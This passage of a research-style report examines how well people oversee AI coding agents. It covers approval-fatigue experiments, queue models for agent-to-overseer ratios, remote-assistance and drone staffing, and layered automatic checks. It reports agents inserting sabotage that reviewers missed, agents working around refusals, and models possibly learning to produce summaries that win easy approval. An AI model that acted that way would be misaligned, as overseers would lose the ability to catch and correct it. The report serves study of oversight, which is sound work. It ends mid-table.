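Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They also discuss *automation bias*, a related problem in which people rely on a system's advice instead of looking at other evidence. Someone may overlook a fault because the system gave no warning, or follow a wrong recommendation even though the correct information is on the screen.

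Experts are affected as well as beginners. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The bias also occurs in teams, so a second person who relies on the same system may miss the same problems as the first. Telling the engineer to pay more attention to quiet agents is therefore unlikely to help much while other agents are waiting for answers.

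## How well do people review AI agents' actions when the requests keep coming?

People review agents' actions badly, and probably get worse as the requests add up. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, about six out of seven approved a dangerous command. The share was about 19 out of 20 among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. But testers missed most of the dangerous commands early in a session too, so tiredness is only part of the problem.

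Whether a person with 20 agents reviews less carefully than a person with three is a different question, and researchers have hardly tested it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic carried out the experiment before it changed Claude Code's default setting, under which users had to approve actions one by one. A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.)

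The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions without asking the user, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped very little. Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

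Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's success rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they may make up more of the later group, which may explain part of the decline.

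Turan (2026) simulated how such a decline could affect safety in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. Each further request makes the reviewer two percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 requests, sending the reviewer every action lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that look riskiest lets 42% through, because the reviewer stays reliable for longer.

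Turan assumed this fatigue curve, and in June 2026 knew of no study that had measured one for people reviewing agents' actions. Anthropic's results suggest the assumption was too optimistic. Its testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when fresh, less than the simulated reviewer catches when exhausted. If real users are similar, sending them fewer requests won't be enough to make them good reviewers.

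### How far the result applies

We can't infer from the experiment how often developers approve dangerous commands on their own projects. The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. This suggests that people also let dangerous actions through on their own projects. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may have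 differed in other ways.

More than 100 developers who worked with coding agents also did badly in a study that Long and colleagues cite. When an agent inserted sabotage into the code, 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. It presumably benefits when customers let its agents do more work, and it says auto mode lets the agents run for longer. It also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so some of the 143 who refused the dangerous one may have been cautious in general and not noticed anything unusual.

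Most importantly, the experiment varied the number of prompts people had answered, not the number of agents they were overseeing. The two are related. If each agent sends three prompts an hour, an engineer with 20 agents will have answered 50 prompts after 50 minutes, while an engineer with one agent will take almost 17 hours. So if answering prompts makes people careless, those with more agents will become careless sooner. But switching between agents might do further harm that this experiment couldn't detect.

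### Which decisions people actually read

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. If one action in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it suggests that users stop to think about some decisions.

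One likely reason is that a plan gives people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products ask for approval. Plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most approval prompts show only a one-line command, the least informative format.

Even a careful user may be unable to judge a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt contained too little information, and in 80 the user let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky either practice is.

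Refusing a request can also seem pointless. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit set by the refusals. According to the same study, people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving, so developers of agents shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust.

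The 39% figure for plans suggests that users read plans closely enough to have an opinion. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't suggest that they would notice one dangerous step in a long plan. Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

Many users have also given agents standing permission to act without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed certain commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is hardly stricter, since a program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

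A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for direct commands. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person, and it is that high even though users have presumably exempted many of the most routine ones.

### Approving less by hand and interrupting more

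Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, described earlier, allows a more favourable interpretation. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted more often, which may be a better way to oversee it than answering every prompt.

Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this, because interruptions often have little to do with catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task.

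Factors other than experience may explain the change in people's habits. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually keen or skilled from the start, and they may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may only have been changing that setting to suit their preferences.

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

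Results can improve even when people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved over that period, so we can't tell what would have happened if people had kept intervening as often.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its later experiment supports this, since most testers approved the dangerous command. But neither study shows that interrupting agents works better than approving each action. A user who interrupts has noticed something, and we don't know how many problems experienced users missed.

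### Mistakes that nothing points out

Researchers have to plant problems in order to count the ones people miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two others, and passed the test but contained a hidden mistake in the last two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

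The engineers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their solution at four or five out of five. An engineer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the correction. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed the mistake, which fits with stopping to read and think. An engineer with other agents waiting may find it hard to stop for long.

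A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task where the test had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The food inspectors described earlier also became stricter after finding problems at their previous stop. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one.

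Better displays seem to help more with some problems than others. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 30 people do arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. The study's display changed colour as the agent's failed steps accumulated, and paused the agent if it got stuck. People did better overall with this display than with text updates, and did no worse at the arithmetic.

By contrast, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Long and colleagues' display, described earlier, had a similar limit.

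### When one person has several agents

No published experiment seems to have assigned people different numbers of AI agents to oversee and counted the mistakes they missed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says researchers still need to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee.

The trial by Long and colleagues is closely related, but it couldn't show whether reviews suffer when requests keep coming, because its tasks didn't require developers to review the agents' code. The developers also chose how many agents to run, and averaged only about two or three at peak.

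The best evidence on people who divide their attention between an agent and other work comes from customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly chose 302 to supervise an AI agent that answered routine enquiries, while they handled other customers themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent. Workers averaged about three open chats at once.

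When an agent handled the routine chats under supervision, customers' ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings for the workers' own chats rose by 0.09 points. Workers who supervised the agent switched away from their own customers less often, which suggests that they moved some of their attention from the routine chats to those that depended entirely on them. Directors similarly shift their attention when one of their companies is in trouble. Pay may also have contributed, since workers could earn a quality bonus on their own chats but were paid for the routine ones by the number of chats.

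Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers had handled alone.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who had to ask again | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring found a problem the agent couldn't solve, and the worker took over | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Automatic monitoring detected frustration, and the worker took over | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
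| The worker took over without being prompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent had reached the limit of its abilities. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated, which tended to happen later in the conversation. They also put in less effort then, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of recovery by that point.

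This comparison probably exaggerates the harm from stepping in late, because it compares customers who were already frustrated with customers who mostly were not. Ratings also fell when the agent finished alone, even though those customers were no more likely to ask again. Much of the overall fall may therefore reflect how the agent communicated rather than how well workers supervised it. The experiment varied whether workers had an agent to supervise, not how many agents they supervised.

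### What people say about the strain

Surveys can reach more people than experiments, but they rely on self-reports. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) reports on a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Of those who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it, according to HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*. Some described a buzzing feeling or mental fog.

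*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of "brain fry". Bedard and colleagues link the condition to more mistakes, decision fatigue and a stronger desire to quit. Fortune (2026) reports that workers using up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, while those using four or more reported much lower productivity.

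The survey doesn't establish that one person can safely oversee three agents, because it counted tools, and an engineer can run 20 agents with a single tool. Workers also rated their own fatigue and productivity, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's confidence poorly matched how well they had done. A survey like this also can't establish cause and effect, since workers with too much to do may turn to more AI tools because they are already exhausted.

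### Does the design of agents wear down their overseers?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces more plans, messages and actions than its user can follow, and keeps asking for approval, so the user gets into the habit of approving quickly. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice and gradually loses the skill needed to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983.

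Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could change how agents behave. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train their models on it, the models may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that people accept without much thought. Users would then have even less reason to look closely. This risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened.

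Passi's fieldwork with Singh shows how much effort good oversight can take. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a scientifically acceptable way. The scientists examined results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. Some answers that looked right turned out to depend on shortcuts, misaligned data or a faulty reference. Passi and Singh conclude that to step in effectively, overseers need to understand what an agent can do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it. They recommend giving people responsibility for oversight only if they also have the time, training and authority to do it.

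The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt, much as they learned when to trust search engines. The experienced users who interrupt Claude Code more often may be an example. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also provides some support. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They may have learned to check more carefully, or just that there were mistakes to find.

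Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The first point is convincing evidence that overseeing agents is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people lose the ability to oversee them. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues give for lost ability comes from other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

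There is little direct evidence on experience, and it supports neither side. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden mistakes than people who rarely did. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. If that result holds up, the engineer's knowledge of the claims software will be more useful for catching mistakes than practice at running agents. To find out whether running agents erodes that knowledge, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years.

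## How many agents should one person be responsible for?

No single number suits every fleet, because some agents need a person every few minutes and others can work alone all night. A company should start by working out how much of the overseer's time the agents' requests take up, and how much is left for busy spells and for checks on quiet agents. In the example below, one engineer can answer the requests of 20 agents, but the agents wait 25 minutes on average for an answer, and the engineer has hardly any time to check those that haven't asked for anything.

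Ratios already in use range from about three to 50 machines per person. The highest are for driverless cars and delivery drones, which are designed to reach a safe state by themselves when something goes wrong.

### From agents to minutes

Utilisation is the share of an overseer's time that requests take up:

utilisation = (agents × requests per agent per hour × handling time in hours) ÷ overseers

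A request is anything an agent sends that a person has to deal with, including finished work. Handling time includes working out again what the agent was doing.

Suppose each agent at the insurance company sends a request once every two hours on average, and each request takes the engineer five minutes. With 20 agents, the engineer gets an average of 10 requests an hour, which take 50 minutes, so utilisation is 83%. With 24 agents, requests would take up the whole hour.

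A company should count its overseers by the time they have for overseeing. If the engineer spends half of each day on other work, the company has half an overseer, and 12 agents are enough to fill that time. The other work may suffer too. In the essay *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou, a chief executive who runs between five and 20 agents, cites research by Gloria Mark that found people take more than 20 minutes to return fully to a task after an interruption.

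### Why waits rise so steeply

With 20 agents, the engineer still has ten minutes an hour to spare, but agents have to wait 25 minutes because requests don't arrive evenly. If four agents ask for help at about the same time, the last one waits about 15 minutes, and other requests may arrive in the meantime.

The simplest queue model assumes that requests arrive at random and that most take less time than average while a few take much longer. The engineer deals with them one at a time. In this model,

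average wait = handling time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

For 20 agents, this is 5 × 0.833 ÷ 0.167, or 25 minutes.

| Agents | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests that wait more than an hour | Average wait if waiting agents send no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 25 minutes | 11% | 10 minutes |
| 22 | 92% | 55 minutes | 34% | 12 minutes |
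| 24 | 100% | Keeps growing | – | 16 minutes |
| 30 | 125% | Keeps growing | – | 31 minutes |

Going from 20 agents to 22 adds only a tenth to the engineer's work but more than doubles the wait. The engineer can only catch up on a backlog in spare time, and the two extra agents cut that from ten minutes an hour to five. Each backlog therefore lasts about twice as long. (These are long-run averages. An engineer who starts every morning with no backlog would see shorter waits with 22 agents, because the queue takes several working days to reach its full length.)

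Waits also depend on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly five minutes, the average wait with 20 agents would be half as long, at 12.5 minutes. If nine requests out of ten took two minutes and the tenth took 32, the average wait would be 53 minutes, even though the average handling time would still be five minutes and utilisation would still be 83%. A company that records only the average handling time would miss the difference in waits.

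The last column of the table is more realistic for agents that stop until someone answers. A waiting agent can't send another request, so the queue can't grow without limit. If each agent works for an average of two hours between requests, excluding time spent waiting, the wait with 20 agents is only about ten minutes, and it doesn't jump at 24.

As an engineer starts more agents, more of them stand idle. On average, about 18 of 20 agents are working, about 23 of 30, and only 24 of 40. The engineer can answer twelve requests an hour, and each answer gives an agent two hours of work, so no more than 24 agents can be working on average, however many the engineer starts. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that has to be done one step at a time limits how much parallel work can speed up the whole job.

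An agent that keeps running after an alarm, by contrast, can do damage until someone responds, so a company should set a much lower limit on the average wait for these alarms.

### Sharing a fleet

Suppose a colleague also has 20 agents. If the two engineers work separately, agents wait 25 minutes on average. If they share all 40 agents and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to about 11 minutes, because neither engineer sits idle while the other has a backlog. Each engineer still does as much work as before.

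For two people, the formula becomes

average wait = handling time × utilisation² ÷ (1 − utilisation²)

At 83% utilisation, the average wait is 5 × 0.694 ÷ 0.306, or 11.4 minutes. If four people shared 80 agents, the average wait would be about five minutes.

Sharing helps most when a company wants quick answers. With a target of five minutes, two engineers could share about 34 agents, compared with 24 if they worked separately. With a target of 25 minutes, they could share 43, compared with 40.

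But when two engineers share a fleet, neither knows every agent well, and even a small increase in handling time can cancel out the benefit. If unfamiliar agents added half a minute to the average request, the average wait would be 29 minutes, longer than if the engineers had not shared. If the increase were a full minute, the 40 agents would take up all of both engineers' time and the queue would keep growing.

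The engineers could limit this problem by keeping their own agents and helping each other only when their own queue is empty. The person who knows an agent would then answer many of its requests. Software should pass on waiting requests automatically, because the evidence from boards gives little reason to expect colleagues to step in unasked.

### Time for agents that ask for nothing

None of these figures includes time for checking on quiet agents. With 20 agents, the engineer has ten minutes left in each hour, which is enough to check each agent for 30 seconds if the engineer does nothing else in that time.

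In the example, each agent's requests take 2.5 minutes an hour. If the engineer also spends one minute an hour checking each agent, each agent takes 3.5 minutes, and 20 agents would require 70 minutes of work every hour. To stay within 50 minutes, the engineer could oversee only 14 agents, or 11 if each check took two minutes.

A minute may be enough to notice that an agent is stuck or working on the wrong task, but probably not to find a subtle mistake. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ran tests and inspected the agent's output but still missed hidden mistakes. The engineer could instead inspect each agent once per eight-hour day for ten minutes. That averages 1.25 minutes per agent per hour, which would let the engineer oversee 13 agents.

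Less frequent checks leave faults undiscovered for longer. If the engineer checks every hour and never misses a fault, a fault goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching the fault, the average is an hour and a half. With one check a day, the averages are half a working day and one and a half working days.

The company has to reserve this time when it sets the ratio. Otherwise, the engineer will tend to spend it on agents that are visibly waiting, and a manager who measures only requests will think the engineer can handle more agents.

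### Similar agents under one person

Twelve of the engineer's 20 agents fix faults in the same claims software. The engineer has to keep only one program in mind for those twelve, which could reduce the handling time. If handling time fell from five minutes to four across all 20 agents, utilisation would fall to 67% and the average wait would fall from 25 minutes to eight. Alternatively, the engineer could oversee 25 agents and be no busier than before.

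The evidence that grouping helps comes mainly from Ljungqvist and Raff's comparison of related and unrelated companies, described earlier. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for AI agents.

Osmani and Danjou both recommend letting several agents finish and then reviewing their work in one sitting. This way the engineer switches between tasks less often, but the first agent to finish waits longest. The approach suits agents that have stopped, but not those that may be doing damage.

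Grouping similar agents under one person is risky because that person's blind spots can affect the work of all of them. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that claims under $500 never need a second signature. All twelve agents may build this mistake into the software, and the engineer will approve it each time. If two engineers each oversaw six of the agents, one of them might notice the mistake.

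A company could keep most of the benefit of grouping by having a colleague review a sample of the work, perhaps one piece in ten. The colleague should look at the code and the original requirements, not just the agent's summary, which could mislead both reviewers in the same way. Similar agents are also more likely to need help at once, which the queue model doesn't account for.

### Driverless cars

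When a driverless car meets something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, it can ask a person in a control centre for advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 of these remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person.

The real ratio is probably lower, since some of the cars must have been charging or under repair. It is more useful to compare the assistants' hours with the number of rides. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time on average, including time spent waiting for requests.

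Waymo can manage with so few people because they answer specific questions instead of watching the cars, and the car's software determines whether to follow their advice. Waymo also designs the cars to cope without an answer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks should likewise make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds.

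Markey put the same questions to seven companies, and some explained how they decide on staffing. Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day, and combines them with forecasts of trips and mileage to set staffing at its centres. It assesses remote assistants on the accuracy and speed of their answers. Any available person with the right training can take a request, so Waymo has a shared pool like the one described above. Its cars resolve most requests on their own before anyone answers.

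Zoox says in its letter that it monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If necessary, it brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre, or reduces the number of cars available to passengers. A company with AI agents could similarly start fewer of them when its overseers are busy.

Outsiders can't check whether these companies have enough staff. The inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo also treats its exact staffing ratio as confidential.

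The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. We don't know whether workload contributed, but the case shows that a company also has to measure how often its staff are right. The engineer's agents are less suited to a ratio of 43 to one, because an agent that misunderstands its task may never ask a question and may not stop by itself.

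### Drones

In the United States, one person may normally fly only one small drone at a time. Companies that want one pilot to fly more need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the limits in these waivers vary widely. Among delivery companies, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allowed one pilot to fly 50 drones, its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline allows ten, and its *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Flytrex allows six.

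Police forces have lower limits. DroneXL (2026) reports that 14 public bodies, mostly police departments, have approval for one pilot to fly up to four Skydio drones. The security company Titan Protection has the same limit, according to DroneLife's *Titan Protection Receives FAA Approval for One-to-Many Drone Operations* (2026).

| Operator | Drones per pilot | Period or date of approval | Some of the conditions |
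|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Up to 50 | May to August 2025 | Only participants in the area, normally no higher than 200 feet |
| Zipline | Up to 10 | November 2025 to July 2027 | Only participants in the area, extra people watching the sky, no paid deliveries |
| Flytrex | Up to 6 | August 2026 to October 2028 | Only participants in the area, extra people watching the sky, no higher than 400 feet |
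| Police and other users of Skydio drones | Up to 4 | September 2025 to March 2026 | At or below 200 feet, or within 50 feet of a structure |
| Titan Protection | Up to 4 | Reported February 2026 | No higher than 100 feet above the ground or an obstacle |

The certificates for Wing and Flytrex don't explain how the FAA arrived at 50 and six. They refer to the companies' applications and state that the safeguards are adequate. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the pilots' workload rather than the aircraft or what each company asked for.

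The safeguards mostly reduce the need for a pilot to act quickly. Wing, Zipline and Flytrex have to program routes in advance and use software that keeps the drones inside a fixed area. Each drone needs its own system for ending a flight safely, and a fault in one must not affect the others. The control station has to alert the pilot when a drone leaves its area, loses its connection or performs poorly.

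Regulators' main question in the Skydio approvals was the pilot's workload, according to DroneXL. Skydio's software shows all the drones on one map and lets the pilot take manual control of any of them with one click. A single command can pause, lower or recall all of them if another aircraft approaches. Each drone can also land by itself if its battery runs low or it loses its connection. DroneXL reports that such emergency functions work separately on each drone, so one drone's emergency doesn't make the pilot lose track of the others, but it cites no test of this.

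An AI agent could have similar safeguards. The company could restrict each agent to certain files, keep a separate way of stopping it, and give the engineer one button to pause all the agents. These safeguards limit the damage from a missed fault, but they don't make the engineer better at noticing that an agent's code is wrong.

### Coding agents

Developers set their own ratios for coding agents out of habit rather than by rule, and these ratios are much lower than Waymo's. Most of the developers described earlier ran two to four agents at once. Osmani advises developers to run only as many as they can properly review, and thinks this is a "low single digit" for most people. Danjou can manage about six on a good day. With 15, he loses track of what some are doing and approves work he hasn't really read.

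These are the opinions of two experienced users, and neither measured how many mistakes he missed. Their opinions also depend on the type of work. Osmani runs separate, well-defined tasks in the background and avoids doing several difficult ones at once. Danjou finds that agents doing long, mechanical jobs need almost no attention, while design work needs a decision every few minutes.

Better automation can reduce requests more than it reduces load. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. If requests in the example became nine times rarer, 20 agents would take up less than six minutes an hour, and by the formula the engineer could oversee 216 agents before running out of time.

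But the agents would still produce work for someone to review. Kai Zhou, the engineer at Nuro, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three sets of code changes waiting in the morning. If each agent produced ten minutes of reviewing every two hours, reviewing the work of 12 agents would fill an engineer's day. This is probably why each developer runs so few agents compared with the number of cars per remote assistant, since Waymo's staff don't have to review each trip before it counts as finished.

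### What the law requires

No law appears to limit how many AI agents one person may oversee. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and stop the system. The article sets no maximum number of systems per person, though it usually requires at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. The engineer's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk.

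A duty to make oversight effective could still rule out a very high ratio of agents to people, but the limit would be hard to specify. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, argues that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. It adds that oversight can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using agents.

Rules for physical machines are more specific. US law limits each pilot to one small drone, although companies can apply for exceptions. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, according to Human Progress, a website that collects data on living standards and technology. They imposed the rule partly because of fears that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and have since relaxed it.

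The FAA has proposed new US drone rules, known as Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the agency would still judge each plan to fly several drones individually. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version is due by 7 December 2026 and was still under government review on 3 December.

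Case-by-case approval makes sense for AI agents too, since the right number of agents per person depends on the tasks. A fixed legal limit would be easier to enforce, but companies could get round it by giving each agent more work.

### Finding the number by experiment

A company can calculate how long its agents will wait, but it has to test its own overseers to find out how many faults they will miss. Research offers little help with this because, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out, most studies of AI oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are largely conceptual.

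Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they are checking, so an organization can't rely on overseers to say when they have too many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review "oversight saturation", and warns that it can happen unnoticed, long before anything fails.

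The best test is to plant faults and count how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. A company could proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the load.** For a few weeks, record how many requests each agent sends and how long each one takes, including reviews of finished work. Add the time for unprompted checks.
2. **Set the limits in advance.** Decide how long agents may wait and what share of faults overseers must catch. Start with a fleet that uses no more than about half of each overseer's time.
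3. **Plant test faults.** Put some in finished work and some in agents that send no requests. Include times when another agent is in trouble, because that is when overseers are most likely to neglect the rest. Make sure that a fault can do no harm if everyone misses it.
4. **Add agents in small steps.** Choose at random which overseers get the larger fleets first. If the most capable people got them, their ability could hide the effect of the extra load.
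5. **Stop when detection falls.** Go back to the last fleet size at which overseers caught enough faults.

The third step requires planting many faults. If overseers catch 16 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 80% to 60%, the company would need to plant about 80 faults at each fleet size. Ten overseers could share these, with eight each, but one engineer working alone would need months to collect enough results.

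Planting faults also makes them more common, which probably makes overseers look harder. If 10 out of 1,000 pieces of work contain real faults, adding 80 planted ones raises the rate from 1% to 9%. Overseers may catch a larger share at that rate than they would in normal work. The company can still compare fleet sizes fairly if it plants faults at the same rate each time, but it shouldn't treat the share of planted faults caught as the share of real faults that overseers catch.

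It should repeat the test when the agents or their tasks change. Motional, another driverless car company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote assistance in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, as its cars learned to get round them. When agents learn to handle the easy cases, the remaining requests may be fewer but each may take longer, so handling times measured earlier can be misleading.

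Overseers may also do badly with even the smallest fleet. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands while working with just one agent. If that happens, reducing the number of agents won't be enough, and a company will need to change what it asks people to check.

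## Which alerts should reach a person?

A person should see alerts about actions that could do serious or lasting harm, and few others. Dangerous actions are rare, so even a good automatic check produces mostly false alarms, and someone who has to read hundreds of them a day will probably miss the few real ones. But filtering out false alarms usually removes some real ones too, so a company also needs a way to find out what its checks miss.

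### Why most alerts are false

An automatic check's false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it doesn't flag. Making a check stricter usually reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Suppose the engineer's 20 agents take 10,000 actions a day, or about one per agent per minute over eight hours, and five of those actions are dangerous. A very good check might flag all five, along with 1% of the harmless actions. About 100 of the 105 alerts would then be false, even though the check is rarely wrong about any particular action, because there are about 2,000 harmless actions for each dangerous one.

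In general,

share of alerts that are real = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. In the example, *p* is 0.05%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05% too, even if the check missed nothing. As agents become safer, *p* falls, and an even larger share of the alerts will be false.

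### A check in two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how auto mode tries to keep both rates low. Fixed rules first allow routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to an AI model, which gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If the model flags the action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.

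| | False alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary actions | Miss rate, 52 real dangerous actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
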